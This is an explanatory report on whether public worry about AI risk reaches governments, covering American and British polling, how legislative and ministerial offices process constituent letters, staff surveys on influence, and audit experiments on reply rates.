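# How democratic institutions register and respond to public concern about AI risk

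## What people fear from AI and how that fear can reach government

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with human thought, such as writing, programming and holding a conversation. Researchers and the public see some familiar risks in it, such as lost jobs, fraud and harm to children. They also see risks from more advanced systems. Criminals or hostile states could use these systems to build weapons, or people could lose control of them, which at worst could lead to human extinction. Governments can respond to these risks with laws, regulators or treaties, or leave AI companies to deal with them.

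In a democracy, the public's view is supposed to influence that choice. Elections come only every few years and cover hundreds of issues at once, so between them people rely on the ordinary channels open to any citizen: letters, emails, calls, meetings, petitions and public consultations. Much of this communication goes to an elected official's office from constituents, the people who live in the area the official represents. The same office also hears from organized interests, the companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that try to influence policy on one side or the other. Whether public worry about advanced AI reaches officials through the ordinary channels, or organized interests dominate what officials hear, depends first on what the worry consists of. When pollsters measure worry, they measure at least three things: whether people agree that AI is risky, how much the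 issue matters to them compared with other issues (its salience), and which harm they have in mind.

### Agreement that AI is risky

The American evidence on the first of these is good and consistent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. He used only surveys that chose respondents at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which can give badly wrong answers. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a sixth random-sample survey from AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The table shows AP-NORC's question alongside three that Roser collected.

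| Pollster and dates (2026) | US adults | What respondents chose between | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm | 55% | 34% |
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or a middle answer | 52% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% | 8% |
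| Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 | A scale of how good or bad AI is for society (only the two extremes shown here) | 17% | 2% |

Public opinion of AI has also become more negative. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and the ratio is now more than five to one. Some of that change could come from the wording, since in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the change is probably too large for the wording alone to explain.

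Democrats and Republicans share a general unease about AI much more than they share a sense of urgency, so how far they agree depends on what the pollster asks. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven percentage points. On AP-NORC's question about speed, the gap was 22 points (76% against 54%). According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious".

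The Pew question can also show how much wording matters. Pew makes people weigh concern against excitement in a single answer, and 37% took the middle option. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about the two feelings separately. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both. An advocate who wants to show that hardly anyone is excited about AI can cite Pew's 9%, an opponent can cite Quinnipiac's 35%, and both would be quoting accurately. The polls took place three months apart, one by telephone and the other on the web, which may account for part of the difference, but most of it surely comes from asking about the two feelings separately.

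In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. Roser reads this as most Americans believing that the risk exists, which is fair, but it doesn't show that they expect AI to threaten human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about an event they put at one chance in a hundred, and the words "could potentially" encourage that answer.

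People also say what they want done about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

### Salience

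People who agree that AI is dangerous may still not consider it when they vote or write to a representative. The magazine The Argument measured this gap in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

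If 27% of voters think AI will probably end the human species, and 25% think so but don't name AI as a top issue, then about 2% think so and do name it. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction, about the same share as among other voters. Rounding could put the true figure anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is very low.

Other polls from the 2026 campaign for Congress show a similar pattern. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October survey. In an Associated Press election survey, published as PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Senior congressional staff had expected as much in April, when only 6% of those surveyed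 for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues.

One result seems to conflict with this finding. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI is a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Both findings can be true. When most people list prices and the economy as their top concerns, other subjects get few mentions, so AI could rank above those issues even if fewer than 10% of people name it.

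Low salience weakens some routes to government more than others. Six percent of registered voters is roughly ten million people, far more than enough to fill every congressional inbox. A politician who wonders whether AI will lose them votes has reason to look at the 6%, while an office that counts emails will see only how many of those people write. But the officials who read the mail also know roughly what voters care about, and a stack of letters on a subject few voters rank highly may look like the work of an organized campaign.

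### The particular fears

Surveys about AI record worries that have little to do with one another. The most familiar is about work. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that far fewer workers, 27%, worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, though that was seven points more than a year before. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reported a similar gap between concern for society and concern for oneself in a study of 16 AI fears by the research group Clearer Thinking. In that study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The top three fears were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

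Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, is more intense. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their local area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. Not all of this opposition reflects fear of advanced AI. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, concerns that could also apply to other large industrial plants. These concerns have still contributed to local protests and become an issue in the 2026 elections.

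Fear of losing control of AI is the hardest to measure, because poll results vary so widely with the question. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* gives a headline figure of 85%, which combines 31% who were extremely concerned, 27% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. A stricter threshold would give 58% or 31%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose that month, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Even among Americans who favor a pause in AI development,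 JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys the public about business, found that only 20% were mainly concerned about safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, about the same as the 21% mainly concerned about data privacy and security.

These distinctions matter to government because different parts of it handle different fears. A county board can refuse a building permit for a data center but can't do anything about an AI system that escapes its developers' control. A member of Congress who gets a letter about electricity bills has no particular reason to file it under AI safety.

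### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

People who want government to deal with the gravest risks have to decide whether to talk to the public about extinction or about jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for jobs and children. It points out that eminent scientists have warned repeatedly since 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity, and that no mass movement has followed despite heavy press coverage. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

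They offer three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unreal. They also engage poorly with anything they can't connect to their own lives, and since nobody has lived through an AI takeover, it is harder for a parent to imagine than a child in trouble.

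An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly because they have to choose between them. Messages about jobs scored best on average. Those about children also did well, and were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

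The experiment shows that when extinction competes with jobs and children for attention, it usually loses, but this is a narrower claim than the paper draws from it. The scores are relative, so a theme can finish last and still move many people. Choosing a message on a screen also may not predict whether someone will write to a representative. Participants in the paper's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The respondents came from five online panels with demographic quotas, a weaker basis than the random samples Roser insisted on. In the historical case, the absence of a movement after the warnings doesn't show how much concern there would have been without them. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has tested their psychological mechanisms on AI directly.

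They also base their strategy on the hope that legislators will respond to nearer harms with measures such as mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which could later help against catastrophic risks too. But they admit that legislators may go no further than age limits for chatbots.

A stronger but doubtful statistic has circulated in support of the same argument, that the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, found public concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years. The survey behind Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* was conducted once, in June 2025, with more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. One round of interviews can't show a two-year trend, so the 67% must come from another survey. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same Seismic data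 and would have every reason to mention a collapse, but they describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, and for the earlier period they cite a survey by the British government's technology department.

There is no basis for calling the difference between the two numbers a fall without evidence that both surveys used the same question with comparable samples in the same countries. Such a drop could easily arise with no change in opinion. On the Verasight question, for example, counting only the people who are extremely concerned turns 85% into 31%. The figure is best left out of the argument.

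The Seismic survey is more useful on who might act. Its analysts sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world, then picked out five whose members were concerned about AI or exposed to it at work and also tended to take civic action. The paper describes two of them. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated, often work in technical jobs, and go to protests much more than average. The "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, vote and sign petitions, and feel fairly secure in their own work. Across the whole survey, however, women and people on lower incomes were the most worried about AI's effects. If the people likely to write to officials are better off than the most worried, officials will get a skewed sample of the public's fear even without lobbying.

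National differences add to the uncertainty. In a Seismic survey published by the think tank Futurion (2026), Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries had been a year earlier, and were particularly pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Like most polling on the subject, these surveys cover rich democracies.

### From a worry to a decision

A worried citizen who wants to influence government through the ordinary channels needs five things to happen.

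1. A person acts. Most people who tell a pollster they are concerned will never contact anyone about it.
2. An office records the message. Staff may log it under the wrong subject, or count it only as one more copy of a form letter, a message that a campaign writes and many people send under their own names.
3. An official learns of it. The record may stay in a database, or reach the official as a line in a weekly tally.
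4. The official's belief changes. This could be a belief about AI itself or about what constituents want, and officials often misjudge the latter. An official who already knew that voters were uneasy learns nothing new from hearing it again.
5. A decision changes. A legislator may be persuaded and still follow the party, or favor a bill that never comes to a vote.

Losses at each step multiply. If, hypothetically, half of all messages survived each of the four steps after the first, one in sixteen would have some bearing on a decision. The effect of a real message also depends on how many came before it, so the thousandth letter may matter when the first did not, or may add nothing. Officials can also learn of public worry from a poll, a news story or a lobbyist, and they can change a vote out of fear of the next election without changing their beliefs.

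Political scientists distinguish service responsiveness from policy responsiveness. Service responsiveness is whether an office answers and helps the people who contact it. Much of that help is casework, in which staff sort out a constituent's personal problem, such as a late benefit payment. Policy responsiveness is whether officials' votes and decisions move with what the public wants. An office can be excellent at one and poor at the other. A prompt, courteous reply to a letter about AI takes some staff time and commits the legislator to nothing, while a vote for safety standards may lose the legislator donations or allies. A legislator who never answers mail may still read the polls and vote as the district wishes. Researchers can easily measure reply rates, but a high rate is therefore weak evidence that letters affect policy.

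Even a strong correlation between letters and votes would not show that the letters caused the votes. Legislators who receive more mail about AI might vote for more AI regulation because the mail persuaded them. But advocacy groups might also aim their campaigns at legislators who already favor regulation, or districts with many technology workers might produce both the letters and the sympathetic legislators. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that someone has measured.

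Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides which legislators receive letters, the two groups will be alike on average in party, district and prior opinion, and in traits nobody thought to record. Any later difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the letters. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people or offices to different treatments in their normal setting and compare what they do. In an audit experiment, one common form, they send officials messages that are identical except for one feature, such as the sender's name, and compare the replies.

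An experiment that varies the name on a letter and counts replies measures only service responsiveness. To measure policy responsiveness, researchers have to randomize which officials are contacted and then track how officials decide. This is much harder because a legislature has a limited number of members, few bills on a subject like AI reach a vote, and a few extra letters are one of many influences on that vote.

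## What happens to a letter inside a legislative or executive office

Suppose a teacher emails her representative in the US House because she is afraid that AI companies will build a system nobody can control. She doesn't know of any bill on the subject, so she asks Congress to do something. Her representative will probably never read the email. Junior staff and interns will log it, decide what it is about and reply, and what the representative learns from it will depend on what they write down.

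House offices have no common procedure for handling letters. For her doctoral dissertation, *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, Abernathy (2015) surveyed staff in 107 of the 435 offices in 2013 and 2014. One representative told her "there are 435 different ways it's done". The offices that took part were much like the whole House in party and seniority, although another 192 declined because they had a rule against answering surveys. Because her figures are more than ten years old and newer software can sort messages and draft replies, they are a better guide to how offices differ than to current numbers.

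### From the inbox to the member

The teacher's email is one of many messages an office receives. When Abernathy asked how many contacts an office received in an average week with Congress in session, the most common answer was 1,000. Eighteen offices reported at least 2,000, and eight reported 5,000 or more in a typical busy week. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the average House office received 12,500 communications a year in the 1970s and 65,000 emails alone in 2020. Congressional staff numbers hardly grew over most of that period, and a representative can employ at most 18 people full-time. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members of Congress on running their offices, says that mail takes up half of all resources in many offices. Even so, 71% of the offices in Abernathy's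 survey said they could effectively handle all the information they received, which is more plausible because many of them keep little of each message.

Because the teacher sent an email, the office will probably at least have a record of her. Abernathy, in *Managing constituent correspondence*, reports that 95% of offices recorded every letter and email, largely because software does it automatically. Staff had to enter other contacts by hand, and only 79% of offices recorded phone calls, 9% Facebook messages and 6% messages on Twitter. If she had instead posted her worry under one of the representative's videos, the office probably wouldn't have recorded it in its database.

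Staff then use her address to check that she is a constituent. An office has little reason to care about the opinions of people who can't vote for or against its member, and Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* reports that many state legislative offices discard messages from outside the district. This rule keeps out organized campaigns from elsewhere, but it also limits what a worried public can do about AI, because a few committee chairs and party leaders have far more say than other members over whether an AI bill gets a vote, and most worried people live outside their districts.

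Next, staff separate casework from requests for meetings and opinions on policy. The teacher's email is an opinion, so a legislative correspondent, the junior employee who handles policy mail, gives it an issue tag. Abernathy found that 89% of offices used such tags, but only 65% also noted which side the constituent took. In the other 35%, a letter demanding strict AI regulation and one demanding none could produce identical records.

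An email that names a bill is easy to file because the bill has a number and the writer is for it or against it. The teacher's email doesn't name a bill or take a position on one. One staff member might file it under technology and another under national security, labor or "other", so emails from several people with the same fear could be tagged differently. Even an office that records positions may be able to record only that she is concerned about AI, and the same entry would fit a neighbor who is angry about a data center.

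Staff may then count her email in a mail report, a summary of incoming mail for the rest of the office. About two-thirds of offices compiled one every week and 8% never did. Of the reports Abernathy asked about, 34% listed every issue constituents had raised, 49% listed only the issues with the most mail, and 17% left issues out altogether. Only nine offices said their reports gave the numbers for and against. More of the reports gave the total volume of incoming mail (71%) or outgoing mail (54%) than a full list of issues, so they were often more useful for checking whether staff were keeping up than for finding out what people wanted.

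A list of top issues tends to leave out a concern that arrives slowly and under several names. If twelve people write about AI in a week and staff file their messages under four tags, each tag averages three messages. If 60 people send a form letter about another subject that week, that subject will make the list instead of AI.

Some offices learn much more from their mail than this. Stokes and her co-authors, who interviewed and surveyed congressional staff, found that offices use their databases to identify the most prominent issues and the balance of opinion among the people who write. In 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal President Obama's health care law, staff went back through the letters about the repeal bill, and one office divided the writers into three groups by what they wanted. But that bill was well known and close to a vote, and nearly everyone who wrote had a clear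 position on it. Staff have much less to count when people write about a general fear of advanced AI.

The same study found that offices tend not to use polls on policy, and that they ask organized stakeholders for their views. Surveys in which most Americans say they are uneasy about AI may therefore have little effect inside an office that relies on its own mail. A trade association may get a call asking what it thinks, while the teacher has to contact the office first and then gets a stock reply.

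To write that reply, the correspondent looks for existing text on the same subject and gets a colleague's approval to use it. If no such text exists, the legislative director and chief of staff often help to write something new and almost always have to approve it. *How congressional offices process constituent communication* cites a study in which members themselves approved new replies in 42% of offices, but approved the use of existing ones in only 28%. So a letter that fits no category may lead somebody senior to decide what the office thinks about losing control of AI. A junior employee can then send the same text to other people who write about it.

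A member's signature on a reply doesn't mean the member has seen it. The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a constituent who received an otherwise polite letter from Congresswoman Jo Ann Emerson that ended with a crude insult. Emerson apologized and said she didn't know how it had happened or who was responsible.

Members see only a small portion of what constituents send, according to LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* Staff in some offices pick out moving personal stories and pass them to the member separately from the mail report. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot has such a story. The teacher fears something that hasn't happened to anyone, so her email is less likely to be passed on, however serious her fear is.

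### Letters to presidents, governors and ministers

The teacher could also write to the president. The White House has its own correspondence office, and under Barack Obama its staff chose ten letters a day for him to read. Those letters, about 3,650 a year in a country of more than 300 million people, could tell him about some individual lives, but they were too few and too carefully selected to show the balance of opinion. A governor's office does similar work for a single state. Its mail could matter most when an AI bill is waiting for the governor's signature, because one person then has to decide by a deadline. Staff still have to count the letters and tell the governor.

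Much more information is public about the mail British ministries receive. A worried person in Britain can write to their member of Parliament (MP), who may forward the letter to the responsible minister. The Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026) shows that departments and agencies received 181,927 letters that year from MPs and members of the House of Lords, 31% more than in 2024. Departments and agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days, and did so in 71% of cases.

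The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI, received only 2,996 of these letters across all its subjects, fewer than 60 a week. It answered 38% of them within 20 working days, and only three other bodies in the data did worse. The immigration services received more than 62,000 letters, over a third of the national total, and answered 89% on time. Much of their mail presumably concerns individual applications, so the overall on-time rate of 71% is a poor guide to how quickly someone with a view on AI policy will get an answer.

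These statistics also leave out anyone who writes to a ministry directly. In April 2025, a minister was asked what figures the government collects on replies to people outside Parliament, and answered that it publishes figures only for parliamentarians (Cabinet Office, *Members*, 2025). The published data therefore don't show how many members of the public wrote to the science ministry about AI, or how long they waited for a reply.

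In Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026), a former civil servant who drafted perhaps 100 replies for various ministers describes how officials write them. Each policy team keeps a script of bullet points approved for public use, and whoever answers a letter picks the points that fit it best. The scripts explain and defend what the government is already doing but leave out doubts and the options ministers rejected, so the reply often answers the question only in part. Junior officials feel safe with the script because anything outside it could be wrong or end up in the press.

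In 2025 the science ministry, DSIT, replied to a letter about the public's need for AI education that goes beyond technical training. The ministry agreed ("As you rightly note"), then listed its action plan, scholarships and conversion courses. A letter about losing control of AI would presumably get a reply in much the same form, with different bullet points.

One advantage of the British arrangement over a congressional mailroom is that the person drafting the reply may work on the policy in question. An official who reads thirty letters about uncontrollable AI could mention them at the next team meeting. But the only performance measure the government publishes is speed, and Public Digital's first-hand account describes colleagues celebrating faster replies but never better ones. New officials learned to get the letter done instead of trying to answer the question.

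### What people write about

Researchers know little about the mail that British MPs receive. The House reports that Parliament received nearly five million items of post in 2005 and just over 1.2 million in 2019, and that it now receives fewer than a million a year, as people have switched to email. One MP told PoliticsHome that she could have 400 unanswered emails at once. Kowol and Toye (2026) are among the few who have studied the subject, using archived collections of MPs' letters for an article in *The Historical Journal* on how MPs managed their mail.

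A more recent sample comes from mySociety, a British charity whose website WriteToThem lets people find and message their representatives. mySociety's *New report*, from December 2025, describes an analysis of 5,400 messages from July to September of that year, using surveys in which people said what they were writing about. The messages fell into two types. Casework, mostly about housing, local services, health and anti-social behavior, was more common in messages to local councillors. Most messages to MPs were campaigning, meaning they were about policy.

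The campaigning messages came mainly from less deprived areas, while casework was spread more evenly. Deprivation was measured by neighborhood, so the individual writers may not have been well off. But if letters about AI policy follow the same pattern, MPs will hear less from poorer areas, even though people on lower incomes were among the most worried in the Seismic survey.

AI is not among the leading topics that mySociety names, which for campaigning were Gaza, climate policy and digital ID. Some people may still have written about AI, since the list leaves out smaller topics, and mySociety cautions that it doesn't know how well its sample represents constituents' messages in general. Digital ID is also a technology issue, but the British government announced a specific scheme that September, which gave people something to oppose. There was no single AI proposal of that kind, and AI's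 low salience in American polls is another reason to expect few letters about it.

### What staff say counts

Congressional staff generally say that personal contact from constituents matters. The best-known surveys come from the Congressional Management Foundation, which asked staff how much various kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. The table shows some of the answers that 194 senior managers and mail staff gave in late 2010, as published in the foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011).

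| Type of contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence | "Some" influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% |
| Individual letter | 20% | 70% |
| Individual email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Advocates usually quote the sum of the two columns, which makes almost everything look influential. By that measure, individual emails score 88%, only slightly above lobbyists at 82%. The first column shows clearer differences. Staff rated a visit well above an individual email, and an individual email far above a form email. They also rated a constituent who speaks for other constituents above an ordinary letter writer, and many of those representatives presumably come from a local business group, union or charity. So even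 by the staff's own account, organized interests do well when they send someone from the district.

Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper (2017), in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, report similar answers from 2015, when 94% of staff said that visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence and 92% said the same of individual emails. Nearly all staff (91%) said it helps to learn how a bill would affect the district, but only 9% often saw this in constituents' messages. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. Someone who writes about a data center can easily supply both by citing an electricity bill and naming a road. The teacher would struggle to do so, because an uncontrollable AI system would affect her district in roughly the same way as every other.

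Form messages with no personal content make up 70% to 90% of what members receive from constituents, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress*. In 2010, 53% of staff agreed that most campaigns of identical messages are sent without the constituents' knowledge or approval, and 47% agreed in 2015. These staff suspect astroturfing, meaning contact that someone has paid for or organized centrally and made to look spontaneous. A person who sincerely shares a campaign's fear of AI and clicks "send" has to overcome that suspicion, whether or not it is justified.

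Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* summarizes another of the foundation's surveys, in which 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personalized emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails would lead the office to consider taking the requested action. The same group's guide, *Write Your Member Of Congress*, reports that 90% said fewer than 100 personalized emails would lead the office to consider the action. Staff were describing what gets a request noticed or considered, and an office can consider a request and still turn it down. The results therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made by advocates, that 50 letters will persuade a member to do what the writers ask.

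None of these figures measures an effect. The staff were estimating how an undecided member would react, and people who answer constituents all day have good reason to believe, and to say, that constituents matter. Trade associations and other organizations with an interest in advocacy have paid for some of the foundation's research, and the foundation itself trains citizen advocates. Its list of influences leaves out campaign contributions. Fitch and colleagues defend this by saying that most of the staff they surveyed don't work on campaigns and rarely hear donors come up in policy meetings. That is a fair reason not to ask them, but the surveys therefore can't show whether letters influence members more than contributions do.

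Survey results also depend on which staff answer. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on a survey of staff in 26 offices, says that recent research found little evidence of "coherent pathways" from citizens' opinions to policy decisions, a much gloomier view than the Congressional Management Foundation's. The foundation praised a survey of correspondents by Samantha McDonald, one of its former research assistants, but warned in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* that answers from junior staff don't apply to the senior staff who advise members on policy. The warning is reasonable, but it also weakens the foundation's own 2010 results, since many of those respondents handled mail too. Few people in an office see the whole route from the database to the member, because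 junior staff know what goes into the database while senior staff know what the member hears.

Besides asking for opinions, Abernathy tested whether representatives whose offices keep fuller records judge public opinion more accurately and vote in line with it more often. They should do both if careful handling of mail helps them understand their districts. She tested their accuracy on a Republican budget plan, the Keystone XL oil pipeline and gun control, and examined their actions in Congress on five issues, including the repeal of Obama's health care law and a trade agreement with South Korea. She found no clear relationship in most of her tests.

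Her results should lower expectations, though they don't show that mail is useless. With about a hundred offices, she could easily have missed a modest effect. The congressional actions she studied came from 2011 and 2012, before her survey, so she had to assume that offices handled mail the same way then. Party loyalty may also have left mail little influence on issues such as health care and gun control. AI divides the parties less, and more members may still be undecided about it, which is the situation the foundation's survey question describes. Letters could therefore matter more on AI than they did on Abernathy's issues, but she studied no comparable issue that could test this.

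### How many letters one district might send

A House district has about 760,000 people. Suppose that 60% of them, or 456,000, worry about AI, and that one in 10,000 of those worried residents writes a personal message to the representative in a given year. The office would then receive about 46 messages. Staff say that fewer than 50 personal messages are enough to get most offices' attention, so one worried resident in 10,000 would be roughly enough.

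The result depends heavily on the assumed share of people who write. If one person in 1,000 wrote, the office would receive 456 messages, and if one in 100,000 did, four or five. One in 10,000 may be too low for a subject that people care about, since a 2016 survey that Fitch and colleagues cite found that 48% of registered voters had contacted a member of Congress within the past five years. It could also be too high for AI, which few voters name as a top issue. Polls cover only adults, and leaving out children would lower the estimate from 46 letters to about 36.

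Timing also matters. If the 46 messages arrive evenly over the year, the office gets less than one a week among roughly 1,000 other contacts, and AI will never appear on its list of top issues. If they all arrive in the week before a committee vote, they make up nearly 5% of that week's mail, and staff will probably notice. The messages also have to be about the same thing. If they are split among jobs, data centers, chatbots and loss of control, the office might get about ten on each and no common request to consider.

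An office with 1,000 contacts a week receives about 50,000 a year. If 10% to 30% of them are personal, that is 5,000 to 15,000 messages, enough for 100 to 300 requests backed by 50 messages each. A representative could plausibly give that many requests some thought, because members decide all the time whether to cosponsor a bill or sign a letter, but few requests could get much thought.

Anyone can organize to meet a threshold this low, including people who want less regulation of AI. If one in ten members of an advocacy group with 460 members in the district wrote, they would send as many messages as all the district's worried but unorganized residents. A company could do the same by persuading 46 local employees to write in their own words. Either could also choose the week, name the bill and make sure every message asked for the same thing.

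## Who gets an answer: the audit experiments

Outsiders can rarely find out how an office tagged a letter or whether the legislator heard about it, but the sender knows whether the office replied. Political scientists have therefore used replies, usually in audit experiments, to test whether officials treat the people who contact them equally. Most of the messages asked for help with a practical matter such as registering to vote, so the results are only an indirect guide to how offices answer letters about AI.

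### How the experiments work

Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, tested whether US state legislators respond less often to Black people than to white people. They emailed legislators in 44 states at their official addresses with a short message asking how to register to vote in the coming election. Half of the emails came from "Jake Mueller" and half from "DeShawn Jackson", names chosen because almost everyone named Jake is white and almost everyone named DeShawn is Black.

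Butler and Broockman sorted legislators by state, chamber, party and whether they were up for re-election, then picked at random within each group who would hear from Jake and who from DeShawn, so that both names went to similar legislators. Each legislator got one email on the first weekend of October 2008, and the researchers counted any reply that arrived by Election Day. Of the 4,859 emails that got through, 56.5% got a reply.

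The estimate is the reply rate in one group minus the reply rate in the other. When the email didn't mention a political party, 55.3% of 806 offices answered DeShawn and 60.5% of 812 answered Jake, a gap of 5.1 percentage points (the rounded rates would give 5.2). Some gap would probably appear by luck even if offices ignored the name, because random assignment can put a few more responsive offices in one group. The standard error measures how large such lucky differences tend to be. With p for a group's reply rate and n for its number of emails, it is:

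√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) = √( 0.553 × 0.447/806 + 0.605 × 0.395/812 ) ≈ 0.0245

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here means from about 0.3 to 9.9 points. So there is decent evidence that the name mattered, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The other two-thirds of the emails asked about voting in a Republican or a Democratic primary. Butler and Broockman included these because Black voters mostly support Democrats, so a Republican office might ignore DeShawn because of how he would probably vote. If that were the only reason for the gap, it should disappear when both men mention the same party.

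| Primary mentioned in the email | Replies to DeShawn | Replies to Jake | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 60.5% | −5.1 |
| Republican | 54.3% | 56.4% | −2.1 |
| Democratic | 57.3% | 55.3% | +1.9 |

The gap disappeared on average, but legislators differed a lot. Republicans still answered DeShawn 4.8 points less often than Jake when both men named a party. When the emails named no party, white Democrats and white Republicans favored Jake by similar margins (6.8 and 7.6 points), while minority Democrats favored DeShawn by 16.5 points. Butler and Broockman conclude that the legislator's own race explains more than party does. This conclusion is less certain than their main result because the comparison included only 183 minority Democrats and researchers can't randomly assign a legislator's race.

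The main result is also weaker than it looks, because the 5.1-point gap between Jake and DeShawn comes from only a third of the experiment. Across all the emails, the gap is about 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. Legislators were 4 to 5 points more likely to answer someone who asked about their own party's primary than someone who asked about the other party's, so sharing the legislator's party made a difference similar in size to the 5.1-point gap.

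### Forty-one experiments together

Many researchers have since used the same design. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa 2017) is a meta-analysis of 41 such experiments, 33 of them American. It averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Officials answered 53% of messages overall, but the rates in individual experiments ranged from 19% to 79%. Nineteen of the experiments also measured the quality of replies, such as whether they were friendly or helpful, and by that standard the rate was 45%. Costa left out a Swedish experiment because the law there requires officials to answer everyone, and nearly all of them did.

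Writers from racial and ethnic minorities were 9.4 points less likely to get a reply. Part of that gap comes from differences between the experiments in whom they contacted and what they asked. When Costa adjusted for differences between studies, the gap fell to 4.6 points, which is probably closer to the effect of the name alone. In the United States, Latino writers were 14.2 points less likely to hear back than white writers, and Black writers 7.3 points less likely.

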